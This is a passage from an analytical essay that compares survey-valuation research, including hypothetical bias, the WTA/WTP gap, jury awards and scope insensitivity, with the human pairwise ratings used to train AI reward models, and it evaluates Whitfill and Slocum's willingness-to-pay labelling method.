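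This may not show that the second group thought more carefully about what they could afford. People who have just recalled giving almost nothing to environmental causes may take that small sum as their limit, even if they would pay more for a treaty. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier survey about a recreation site, in which asking people to add up their yearly recreation spending raised WTP. A budget question can apparently raise or lower WTP, depending on which part of the budget it makes people think about.

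Reminders may still help in combination with other methods. In a second meta-analysis, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), Penn and Hu studied cheap talk, a script that tells respondents that people tend to overstate their values and asks them not to. Cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20% on average, and by more when the survey also included a reminder of budgets or substitutes.

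Hypothetical bias probably arises only partly, if at all, because respondents forget their budgets. If reminding people of their budgets barely changes what they say they would pay, the imagined budget may not have constrained them much. In that case, surveys are more like ratings, which have no budget, than their definitions suggest.

### Choices show order but not strength

People on a budget have to decide which improvements matter most, because money spent on one is not available for another. Whitfill and Slocum show what can go wrong when people don't have to make that decision. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B gives slightly better-worded replies on two others. The correction is worth 100 to the developer and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though its improvements are worth only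 0.4 in total.

More generally, no training method that learns only which output won each comparison can always pick the best available model, however many comparisons it uses. The proof uses two prompts and two models. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better reply to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which reply is better for each prompt, so they would record the same comparisons. The method must therefore pick the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

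Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often raters choose an output measures agreement rather than importance, so the Bradley-Terry model cannot recover strength of preference from choice frequency. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to one with such a mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model gives both differences about the same size. With the usual single label per pair, there is also no frequency to observe.

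Whitfill and Slocum add a less convincing argument. They collected stated values for many pairs of outputs and found that the distribution of these values was more sharply peaked than the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. But the formula assumes that curve only for the random part of a rater's judgment of one pair, not for how differences in quality vary across pairs, so the mismatch isn't evidence against it.

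The theorem is sound, but it covers only what a method can learn from the comparisons. Developers can use other knowledge by including more medical prompts in the training data or giving each one ten times the weight. This supplies some of the missing information without asking raters how strongly they feel.

### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to have labellers rank two replies and enter the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Training then adjusted the scores so that the difference between the two replies' scores matched the stated sum. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and labellers reported that the extra question made each comparison take only 6–10% longer.

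Labellers gave only some of these judgments in dollars. The team also tried asking them to value improvements relative to one reference improvement, whose value it set at 1. The published dataset combines both kinds of answer.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model she preferred overall. The researchers compared ordinary direct preference optimization, which uses only the winners, with a version that uses the stated sums. The version with sums picked the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for the ordinary one. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with sums was right 92% of the time and the ordinary method 33%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because a tie counted as correct for both methods.

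This is good evidence that the sums carry information about strength of preference, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the same people gave both the sums and the overall verdicts. A labeller who cares too much about polite wording would put too high a sum on it for each prompt and then prefer the more polite model overall.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a full chatbot on the data. On Arena-Hard, a test that counts wins against GPT-4, the version with sums won 5.9% of its comparisons and the ordinary version won 3.8%. Both rates are low, and they report no margin of error for the difference. On new prompts, the two versions produced the preferred reply about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with high stated values, the version with sums did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%.

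Only five people provided the labels, some of them undergraduates and others freelancers with experience of the work. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared comparisons. If agreeing means picking the same winner, they would have agreed 50% of the time by guessing.

The labellers probably valued each pair separately, without an overall budget. Whitfill and Slocum don't mention a total when they describe the instructions, and in their conclusion they suggest a fixed budget as an idea for future work. However, one of their figure captions describes the sums as coming "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts". With 25,000 comparisons and five labellers, each would have handled about 5,000. A labeller who offered $1 per comparison would have promised $5,000, which is about 333 hours' pay at the study's rate of about $15 an hour.

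The theory behind the method also lacks a budget constraint. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on true willingness to pay finds the best model. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. Under this assumption, a budget never affects anyone's answers, so the method restores money as a unit of measurement without the constraint that makes people choose how to spend it.

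### Whether hypothetical bias comes back with the money

The labellers never paid, so hypothetical bias could affect their answers. Whitfill and Slocum cite Murphy and colleagues to argue that this isn't a serious problem because economists often find that real and hypothetical sums are "not majorly dissimilar".

The citation to Murphy and colleagues only partly supports Whitfill and Slocum. The median ratio of 1.35 suggests that a typical study finds a modest gap. But Murphy and colleagues also report a mean of 2.60 and warn against dismissing the very high ratios as outliers, and most later reviews put the average overstatement nearer to two. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a sum, as Whitfill and Slocum's labellers had to. The evidence on this last point is mixed, since Schmidt and Bijmolt found that, for consumer goods,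 direct questions about price produced less bias than choices among products with different prices and features.

The average gap between stated and real values matters less here than whether the gap is proportionally the same for large and small sums. If labellers overstated everything by 35%, the trade-offs between prompts would stay the same, but they would change if labellers overstated large sums by a higher percentage. Murphy and colleagues report that large sums are overstated more. In their basic equation, a stated $26.55 corresponds to a real payment of $10.24, and a stated $7.18 corresponds to $3.89. Suppose model A makes one improvement that labellers value at $26.55, while model B makes three that they value at $7.18 each. Model A is ahead on stated value, $26.55 to $21.54, but converting each value with the equation puts model B ahead, $11.67 to $10.24.

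| | Stated value | Predicted real value |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: one large improvement | $26.55 | $10.24 |
| Model B: three small improvements | $21.54 | $11.67 |

Training on the stated sums favors model A, although people would actually pay more for what model B offers. Murphy and colleagues' equation comes from studies of very different goods, and the pattern may be partly a statistical artifact, so these figures can't be used to correct the labels. But they show that hypothetical bias can distort the strength of preferences, which the sums are supposed to measure. Dividing each labeller's answers by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, would not correct this, because it divides large and small sums by the same number.

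Researchers could try collecting real money. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a lottery in which a person states the most she would pay for a product and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she buys the product at that price; otherwise she keeps her money. Her best strategy is to answer truthfully. If the product is worth $2 to her and she claims $4, she may have to buy it for $3, and if she claims $1, she may miss the chance to buy it for $1.50. This is difficult to apply to AI outputs because a user has to read both replies to know how much better one is, and by then she already has the better reply and no reason to buy it.

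Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each rater 100 points to divide among ten pairs of replies. Points she gave to better spelling in one pair would then be unavailable for corrected medical advice in another. The points have no value outside the task, so she has no real payment to overstate. She might spread them evenly to save effort, but researchers could detect that from her answers.

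### A precedent in health economics

Health economists have a similar dispute about whether people should have to give something up when they value an illness. To compare treatments, they need a number for each condition, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. One method is a rating scale, on which people mark how good or bad the condition is from 0 to 100. Another is the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition.

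Someone might rate chronic back pain at 70 on the rating scale, giving a value of 0.7. In a time trade-off, she might give up only one of ten years of life to be free of the pain, giving a value of 0.9. Curing the pain for ten years is then worth three years of healthy life by the first method and one year by the second. Differences in this direction are common. People can rate a condition lower on a scale without giving up anything, but a lower value in the time trade-off means giving up more of their lives.

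Many health economists prefer the time trade-off for this reason, but its results are distorted too, because some people refuse to give up any time for a mild condition and others care much more about the next few years than about distant ones. Respondents also don't actually lose any years, so the method resembles a contingent valuation survey more than a purchase. David Parkin and Nancy Devlin argued in 2006 that the theoretical case against rating scales was weaker than their colleagues assumed.

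A rater who chooses "much better" on a five-point scale is like the person marking back pain on a line, while Whitfill and Slocum's labellers are more like the person giving up imaginary years. If the precedent holds, the two methods should mostly agree on which improvement is larger but could differ considerably on how much larger, and neither answer is obviously correct.

### Costs that fall on readers

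Without a budget, raters can also ignore the burdens their choices place on other people. Suppose the full-page letter about the boiler is slightly more thorough than the short one. A rater can choose it without giving anything up, but the landlord has to read the extra paragraphs, and later users have to read longer answers if their chatbot has learned to write at that length. The developer pays for the extra computing. In a survey like the one in Alaska, the respondent at least sees a cost next to the benefit.

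In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that rewarding a chatbot for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their tests. In *Does Style Matter?* (August 2024), the Chatbot Arena team added length and formatting to the statistical model behind their rankings. Length had the largest effect of the features they tried, and some models fell in the rankings once the team controlled for it.

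The more recent *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that preference models rely on surface features more than people do. If so, some of the bias toward length comes from training rather than from the raters, and giving raters a budget would not remove that part.

Whitfill and Slocum provide some evidence that putting a price on improvements shifts training away from style. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort test pairs by whether the preferred reply was better in substance or in style. On the style pairs, the chatbot trained only on which reply won produced the preferred reply 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the one trained with stated sums. On the substance pairs, the chatbot trained with sums was ahead, 47.2% to 44.8%. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in each group, so the differences, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance.

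Raters may have good reason to prefer longer replies. A longer letter may cite the rule that gets the boiler repaired, and a tenant might gladly read another paragraph for that. But a rater's choice doesn't show whether the extra text is worth a minute of someone's time or barely worth a second.

A rater who compares two letters properly reads both before choosing, so choosing the longer one takes her no extra time. If she works by the hour, her employer pays for the reading time. If she earns a fixed sum per comparison, long outputs lower her hourly earnings, but she makes up for this by skimming, and a skimmed letter may get credit for looking thorough.

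Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may have had to read the whole reply to find what they needed, so they could penalize length more than annotators do when comparing replies. A company with both kinds of data could test this by estimating how an extra hundred words affects clicks and comparisons on similar prompts.

Longer replies take each reader only a little more time, but the time adds up. In the earlier best-of-100 example, selection lengthened the average reply from 200 words to 267. At 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed, the extra 67 words take about 17 seconds to read. Across a million replies, this comes to roughly 4,650 hours.

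Developers can penalize length by subtracting a small amount from the reward for every word. If the full-page letter is 280 words longer than the short one and gets an undeserved bonus of 0.8, a penalty of about 0.003 per word would cancel the bonus. But it would also lower the reward for a reply that needed its 280 extra words. Developers can't work out the right penalty from the raters' choices, because no rater had to give anything up for a longer reply.

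## No payment vehicle and no money scale

People who answer a valuation survey have to imagine paying in a particular way, such as through the federal tax in the Alaska survey, and express what they care about in dollars. Economists trace several survey failures to the payment method, and some psychologists blame the dollar scale for much of the variation in the answers. Ratings of AI outputs involve neither payment nor dollars.

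### Protest answers

Suppose economists ask 100 households how much tax they would pay to clean up a river. Sixty would pay $50 each. Twenty don't care about the river and say zero. Another 20 want a clean river but also say zero, because they think the factory that polluted it should pay. If the economists count all 40 zeros, the mean is $30. If they drop the 20 protest answers, it is $37.50, but they then have to assume that the protesters value the river as much as the other 80 households do on average.

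People also protest when a survey offers them money. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, left out a British survey on safety because 81% of its respondents would not accept the proposed trade at any price. Some may have felt that no sum could make up for the danger, while others may have objected to the question, and their refusals don't show which.

Raters have no bill to protest against, but they can object to both outputs, and many interfaces still make them choose one. In the earlier example, 62% of raters chose the short letter to the landlord. Suppose half the raters now think neither letter is fit to send. If they choose at random, the short letter's share falls to 56%. If they all pick the short letter because it contains less to object to, its share rises to 81%, and the reward model learns to score brevity higher because of raters who disliked both letters.

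Letting raters skip a pair can cause the same problem as dropping protest answers. Suppose 100 raters compare a cautious and a blunt reply to a political question. Forty of them think a chatbot should stay out of politics and would choose the cautious reply if they had to. Of the other 60, 40 prefer the blunt reply and 20 prefer the cautious one. If everyone answers, the cautious reply wins with 60% of the votes. If 30 of the objectors skip the pair, it gets 43% of the remaining 70 votes and loses. A developer can check for this by comparing how often raters skip different kinds of prompt.

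Forced choices do have one advantage over stated sums, because they show which of two problems a person cares about more even when the person states the same sum for both. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment in which people stated what they would pay to deal with various environmental and health problems. In about 40% of comparisons between two problems, the sums were equal, usually because both were zero.

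### Different ways of paying

Respondents may also value the same good differently when the payment vehicle changes. Someone might vote for a tax that everyone has to pay but refuse to donate because she expects her neighbors to give nothing. Ryan Wiser tested this in a survey of more than 1,500 Americans about renewable energy, published in 2007. He found some evidence that people would pay more if everybody had to contribute than if payment was voluntary. Their answers were also closely related to how much they expected others to contribute.

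This cause is missing from ratings. The nearest equivalent is probably the wording of the question. A rater may find one reply more helpful and the other safer, so her choice can depend on which quality the instructions mention.

### Starting-point bias

Many surveys mention a price before asking people how much they would pay, which can shift their answers toward that price. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment by Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden on what people would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. People in the main groups first said whether they would pay a given amount and then stated the most they would pay. Those who first considered $5 offered an average of $20.30, while those who first considered $400 offered $143.12. Raising the first price by $395 raised the average answer by about $123, or 31 cents for each dollar.

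The same people also estimated the height of California's tallest redwood. Their average estimate was 282 feet when the first question mentioned 180 feet, and 844 feet when it mentioned 1,200. Estimating a tree's height involves no payment, so the effect can't be only a reaction to paying. According to Kahneman and colleagues, a starting number has this effect when people are unsure of the answer and the procedure makes them consider that number as a possible answer.

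Yes/no questions don't avoid the problem. Across the five questions in the experiment, 4.3% of people who answered freely gave a figure above the highest starting number, while 21.6% of those asked about that number said it was too low. For the two questions about money, the mean calculated from yes/no answers was about four times the mean of the free answers, or about twice with a different statistical method. This could affect surveys like the one in Alaska, which rely on votes at stated prices.

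A pairwise comparison contains no starting number, so this bias should be absent. It could return if raters score outputs with a slider. A slider that always starts at 50 may pull every score toward the middle, which shrinks the differences but mostly preserves the order. The bias is more serious if the interface shows a score suggested by another AI model. If that model overrates long replies, raters who only partly adjust its scores will overrate them too, and the error becomes linked to a feature of the reply. The pull may be weaker than it is for people guessing the height of a tree, because raters can read the reply in front of them and may be less uncertain.

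### The gap between WTA and WTP

In a typical experiment on willingness to accept (WTA), researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask how much money they would want for it. Other people, who don't get a mug, say how much they would pay for one. The owners usually ask for considerably more.

Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies of this gap. In their main sample of 201 experiments, mean WTA was on average 7.17 times mean WTP, but the median ratio was 2.60. The average ratio was about 10 for public goods and for health and safety, 2.9 for ordinary private goods and 2.1 for lotteries. Experiments with real money did not produce significantly lower ratios than hypothetical ones, so the gap isn't just a form of hypothetical bias.

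Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods and that hypothetical payment doesn't fully explain it. They also found a smaller gap among people with experience of valuing the good, on which Horowitz and McConnell had found mixed evidence. In studies that used procedures rewarding people for stating their true value, Tuncel and Hammitt found a smaller gap, while Horowitz and McConnell found a larger one.

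Economists also dispute the cause. Many attribute the gap to an endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they own it. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect"*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) proposed that the gap arises because people misunderstand the experiment. An owner might ask for more than the mug is worth to her, as she would when haggling, although the rules give her no reason to. When they used procedures designed to prevent such misunderstandings, the gap for mugs disappeared.

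Later studies have challenged this result. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed that there was no gap for mugs but found a persistent one for lotteries under the same procedures. Plott and Zeiler replied that they had aimed to test the endowment effect for goods such as mugs and candy, where procedures could turn the gap "on and off". Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate the 2005 result.

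The dispute matters little for ratings of AI outputs. Raters don't own either output and don't have to understand a procedure for buying or selling, so the gap should be absent whether ownership or misunderstanding causes it.

A preference for the familiar could take its place if the interface labels one output as the current model's. Suppose two outputs are equally good, but raters choose the labeled one 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the label adds 0.20 to the current model's score. A new model that would win 52% of unlabeled comparisons would then win only 47% and appear worse than the old one. Developers can avoid this by hiding which model wrote which output. However, they can't hide an update from regular users, who may click thumbs-down because a familiar style has gone.

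### Outrage in points and in dollars

Ratings also lack a money scale. Research on juries provides the clearest evidence of how a money scale affects people's answers. American juries can award punitive damages, a sum added to compensation to punish the defendant. *Punitive Damages*, a book on jury research, describes two identical lawsuits against BMW, heard by the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing.

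*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) tested whether jurors disagree about how wrong a company's behavior was or only about the dollar amount. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for a legal audience. In the experiment, 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county each read ten short descriptions of cases in which a company's product had injured a customer. The cases varied in whether the company was medium-sized or large, and some also varied in whether the injury was severe or mild, which made 28 versions in all. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was and another rated how severely it deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars.

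The researchers then simulated juries. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this with new draws and measured the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. It was typically 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment but only 0.42 for dollars. With 30 people on each jury, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80, still lower than the correlations for outrage and punishment with 12.

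The average punishment ratings of men and women, of rich and poor, and of Black, white and Hispanic respondents also put the cases in almost the same order. However, the simulated awards for the case with the highest punishment rating ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million, even without the most extreme 5%.

Exxon paid for this study while it was fighting a large punitive award over the Alaska oil spill, so it had an interest in evidence that such awards are arbitrary. Sunstein and colleagues say that the company is not responsible for their conclusions. The study's simulated juries never discussed a case. *Punitive Damages* covers later experiments with more than 600 mock juries, which again found that moral judgments agreed but awards were erratic.

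### Why dollar answers vary so much

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade explain the noise by comparing dollar answers to the numbers people assign to the loudness of tones in psychology experiments. If nobody tells people what number to give the first tone, one person may start at 5 and another at 500. Both may agree that the next tone is twice as loud, but their numbers will still differ by a factor of 100.

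Jurors have the same problem. For the same three cases, one juror may award $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000, and another $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. They agree on the order and even on the ratios. But as with pooled scores for AI outputs, a mild case can get a larger award than a serious one if different jurors decide them.

If this explanation is right, most of the noise should disappear once researchers ignore the size of each person's numbers and use only her ranking of the cases. The table gives the share of variation in the answers that comes from differences between the cases or issues. A higher share means that the answers depend more on the case or issue and less on who is answering. The bottom four rows come from a study of 37 environmental and other public issues.

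| Question | Original answers | Logarithms | Each person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the company | 29% | | 42% |
| Severity of punishment | 49% | | 58% |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 6% | 42% | 51% |
| Political support for a program | 8% | | 26% |
| Importance of the problem | 16% | | 28% |
| Satisfaction from contributing | 12% | | 26% |
| Willingness to pay in dollars | 4% | 8% | 23% |

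Ranking raises the share for punitive damages from 6% to 51%, which is higher than the share for outrage. The people who gave erratic sums evidently had fairly consistent views about which cases were worse. A pairwise comparison ranks two outputs, so it should remove the noise from the money scale.

Some disagreement remains even without a money scale. In the study of public issues, differences between the issues accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's rankings. Some of the rest came from careless answering, and some presumably came from real disagreement about what matters. Raters of AI outputs can differ for the same reasons.

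### Attitudes expressed in dollars

Kahneman and colleagues go further and argue that people who state a WTP are not reporting an economic value at all. In their view, respondents have an attitude, a feeling for or against something, and express its strength in whatever units the survey asks for. They write an answer as

X = A + S + e

where A is the feeling, S is whatever is specific to the question, and e is random error. They claim that A accounts for most of the differences between issues.

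Their evidence includes the study of 37 issues, in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum each answered one of the four kinds of question in the lower part of the table. The researchers ranked the issues by the average answer to each kind of question. These rankings correlated at 0.76 to 0.87, hardly lower than the reliability of the separate measures. An earlier study, *Stated willingness to pay for public goods* (1993), found that average WTP for 16 issues also closely followed simple ratings of importance.

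If this account is right, ratings of AI outputs remove the dollar scale but still record an attitude, so they also omit whatever that attitude leaves out. Attitudes often leave out quantity, for example, which is one explanation of scope insensitivity.

The question also affects which facts people ignore. In the jury experiment, outrage was the same whether the injury was severe or mild, but people wanted harsher punishment when it was severe. The size of the company affected only the dollar awards, presumably because a fine that ruins a small firm hardly hurts a large one. Replacing dollars with ratings therefore removed useful information as well as noise. Similarly, a rater asked which of two replies is more offensive might ignore which would do more damage if someone acted on it.

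Attitudes also depend on what people compare a thing with. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with 114 potential jurors and two cases, one about a child's injury and the other about business fraud. People who saw only one case awarded a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. The fraud seems serious compared with other financial offenses, but much less serious compared with a child's injury.

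People's preferences can reverse depending on whether they state sums or choose between options. When people stated sums for an ecological problem and a public health problem, only 41% of those who gave different amounts offered more for public health. When other people chose between the two, 66% of the choices favored public health. For pairs of problems of the same kind, sums and choices gave similar results.

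This is mostly reassuring for comparisons of AI outputs, because two replies to one prompt are usually of the same kind. Reversals seem more likely when one reply answers the question and the other refuses, or when users rate replies one at a time. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a good limerick and a thumbs-down to flawed medical advice, even though she would rather lose the limerick than the advice.

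### The economists' reply

Defenders of contingent valuation answer that many of these anomalies come from badly designed surveys or have ordinary economic explanations. People may pay little for a second clean lake because they already have the first. Open questions and votes may also give different values because they create different incentives. Someone asked to state a sum might name a low one, hoping to pay less, while a voter has no reason to vote against a program that is worth its price to her. Michael Hanemann, a member of the Alaska team, added that a vote is a realistic task and surveys of voting intentions often predict real results fairly well.

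Kahneman and colleagues reply that yes/no questions also produced higher estimates than open-ended questions when people were asked the height of redwoods, which nobody has an incentive to misstate. They accept that a survey may predict a vote, but only a vote with the same wording and context.

The high correlations don't settle this dispute, because a person with ordinary economic preferences would also tend to pay more to address problems she considers important. The reversals are stronger evidence for the attitude account, because a fixed order of preferences should not change when the question does. But all this evidence comes from hypothetical questions, and Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the economic model may still hold for decisions with real consequences.

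Not all economists defend the surveys. The OECD notes in its review of contingent valuation that Jerry Hausman, a long-time critic, called the method "hopeless" in 2012. He concluded that respondents make up their answers on the spot.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that no stable dollar value exists, but they think people's average attitudes can still rank similar things reliably, which is most of what training a reward model requires.

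### Scores from 0 to 100

A score from 0 to 100 brings back part of the scale problem. The limit at 100 prevents the enormous differences that occur with dollars, but raters can still use different parts of the scale. In the study of public issues, people rated importance from 0 to 6, and converting their ratings to ranks still raised the share of variation due to the issues from 16% to 28%. Sunstein and colleagues also expected people who see one case alone to place it near the middle of the scale, and they report finding this tendency. A rater who scores a single reply might do the same, which would make good and bad replies look more alike.

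Pairwise comparisons avoid both problems because raters don't have to decide what a 70 means. Asking how strongly raters prefer one output brings back some of the difficulty, since one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Asking for the strength of preference in dollars, as Whitfill and Slocum did, brings back the unbounded scale, so they had to standardize each labeller's amounts.

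Developers who need scores for AI outputs could show every rater the same reference reply with a fixed score of 50. Researchers can do this in loudness experiments by playing a standard tone and telling everyone to call it 10. Kahneman and colleagues suggest benchmark cases for environmental damage, similar to the standard oil spills that the NOAA panel proposed. The reference reply should work best if it answers the same prompt as the reply being rated. Raters who scored medical advice against a poem would be comparing different kinds of things, and the reversals occurred in comparisons of that sort.

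## No public good

A clean coast is a public good, open to everyone and not used up by anyone, while a sandwich is a private good.

The difference matters in surveys because one household's payment hardly changes how much of a public good there is. Unlike someone who buys $10 worth of sandwiches, someone who gives $10 to famine relief can't expect to notice any effect. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, argue that people give anyway because giving produces a warm glow.

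They distinguish two models of what survey respondents do. Contingent valuation assumes a purchase model, in which a respondent compares the world as it is with one where there is more of the good but she has less money. In the contribution model, she supports a good cause, and the sum she names expresses how strongly she feels about it. She might then offer the same amount to end famine in Ethiopia as to end it in all of Africa. If these were purchases, the equal sums would mean she places no value on relief for the rest of Africa once Ethiopia has been saved.

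A rater who chooses between two letters to a landlord isn't supporting a cause, so warm glow shouldn't affect her choice. She may still be insensitive to scope, depending on what produces that insensitivity.

### The bird study

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a study of migratory waterfowl (often misreported as seabirds) that died in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area, far from the birds' migration route. They asked for the most each household would pay every year, through higher prices for oil products, to cover the ponds with wire nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

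| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the route, as described to respondents | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

Judging by the spread of the answers, the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programs has a margin of error of about $29. Even at the top of that range, people would pay less than 50% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

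The study has several weaknesses. Shoppers filled in the questionnaire themselves in 10 to 12 minutes, and the team excluded 29% of the answers, including protests and implausibly large sums. Shoppers may also have missed the contrast between the percentages, since "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" both sound small. Exxon paid for the research, expecting a lawsuit over the Alaska spill, although a team member later wrote that the company had not influenced it.

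While developing the questionnaires, the team found two other reasons why people might ignore the number of birds. Many participants estimated what a program would cost instead of what it was worth to them, and nets over the same ponds cost the same however many birds they save. Others worried that children might fall into the ponds. The team changed the wording to address both problems, but some shoppers may still have based their answers on cost or children's safety.

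### Moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. They asked respondents how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and the causes with the highest ratings tended to attract the largest sums. They also found that people offered similar amounts for goods of very different scope, such as disaster preparedness as a whole and rescue equipment and personnel, which are only a part of it.

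Kahneman and Ritov repeated the satisfaction question for 19 of the 37 public issues in their survey of San Francisco museum visitors, described earlier. The ranking of those 19 issues by expected satisfaction had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by willingness to pay. This fits the idea of moral satisfaction but doesn't prove it, because people would presumably also get more satisfaction from supporting something they value more.

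In the same survey, people sometimes offered more for a part than for the whole. Some visitors read a headline saying that pollution threatened reptiles on the Mexican coast, while others read the same headline about sea turtles or lizards. People offered more to help the turtles than to help reptiles in general, which include turtles. They also offered more to deal with a rise in a type of cancer among the young than among people of all ages. People would not do this if they were buying a quantity, because they would be paying more for less of it. But these results don't show whether people wanted the satisfaction of saving turtles or simply had a more appealing animal in mind.

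### Whether better surveys respond to quantity

Defenders of contingent valuation accept that a survey can produce scope insensitivity. Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that careful design, testing and interviewing can generally prevent it. He lists many studies in which people offered more for a larger good, and emphasizes two large surveys on which he was the lead author. Both used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids. If respondents in those surveys had ignored quantity, differences as large as the ones observed would have occurred by chance less than one time in a thousand.

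Critics reply that a difference can be statistically significant and still be far too small. In the bird study, the $8 difference would have been significant with about 3,800 usable answers per version instead of fewer than 300, but it amounts to 10% more money for a hundred times as many birds.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, reviewed the studies that had tested for scope and found only three in which anyone could judge whether the response was large enough. This is hard to judge because economic theory doesn't require saving 200,000 birds to be worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000. People may care most about saving the first few thousand, so a smaller increase can be rational.

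Even those three studies are in dispute. The review argued that the significant effect found in a survey by Chapman and colleagues was too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, answered that this criticism was invalid because the reviewers had misinterpreted their study. The NOAA panel had named inadequate responsiveness to scope as a reason to call a survey unreliable, but that phrase does not specify how much response is adequate.

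The important result for ratings is that people respond to quantity in some surveys but not in others. Better maps and photographs shouldn't reduce the warm glow from supporting a cause, so if they are why people respond to quantity, warm glow can't be the whole explanation. But careful surveys often differ in other ways too, such as asking for a vote on a tax instead of a donation. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a 1994 test of the contribution model, found that a psychological theory of altruism could explain what people said they would pay, except when the payment was a tax, perhaps because a tax makes people think less like donors.

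### Three explanations of scope insensitivity

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with warm glow. The results were also generally inconsistent with the ideas that people think of the task as a contribution or have a fixed budget for certain goods. They instead favored a prominence explanation, in which people give most weight to the most noticeable aspect of a good.

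People may also judge by a typical image, such as a single oil-soaked bird, however many birds are affected. Kahneman and colleagues see insensitivity to quantity as a normal feature of emotional judgments. Baron (1997) similarly concludes in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often judge how important a type of good is and ignore how much of it is on offer.

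Finally, respondents read about quantities they never see. A shopper in Atlanta saw one number, with no other version to compare it with, and may not have known whether 20,000 dead birds was a lot. In a study Kahneman and Ritov describe, people offered similar sums to preserve 110 or 10,000 acres of wetland in New Jersey. The larger program was somewhat more attractive when people compared it directly with another environmental program, so some of the insensitivity to size may depend on how researchers ask the question.

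Ratings of AI outputs involve no public good, but warm glow is the only effect that clearly disappears as a result. A rater may still judge a whole reply by its most striking mistake. Raters should have much less trouble with unseen quantities, because a pairwise comparison provides the contrast that the shoppers lacked, but it doesn't reveal a factual error to a rater who can't recognize it.

### One factual error or five

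Suppose two replies explain a tenant's rights when a boiler breaks. They are equally good except that one contains a single factual error and the other contains five of similar seriousness. Each error should lower a reply's score by 0.3, so the reply with one error should score 1.2 higher. The table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to show what share of raters would choose that reply.

| How raters treat the errors | Average perceived difference | Share choosing the reply with one error |
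|---|---|---|
| They notice every error and count it fully | 1.2 | 77% |
| They notice every error, but each one after the first lowers the score by only 0.05 | 0.2 | 55% |
| They notice one error in five, and count it fully | 0.24 | 56% |

If warm glow were the only cause of scope insensitivity, raters who notice the errors would behave as in the top row. The middle row represents judgment by a typical image, and the bottom row represents errors on the screen that most raters don't recognize.

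The middle and bottom rows produce almost the same data, but a developer could tell them apart by marking every error in red for some of the raters. If the share among those raters rises from about 55% to 77%, the other raters had missed the errors. If it stays near 55%, the other raters had noticed the errors but hardly cared how many there were.

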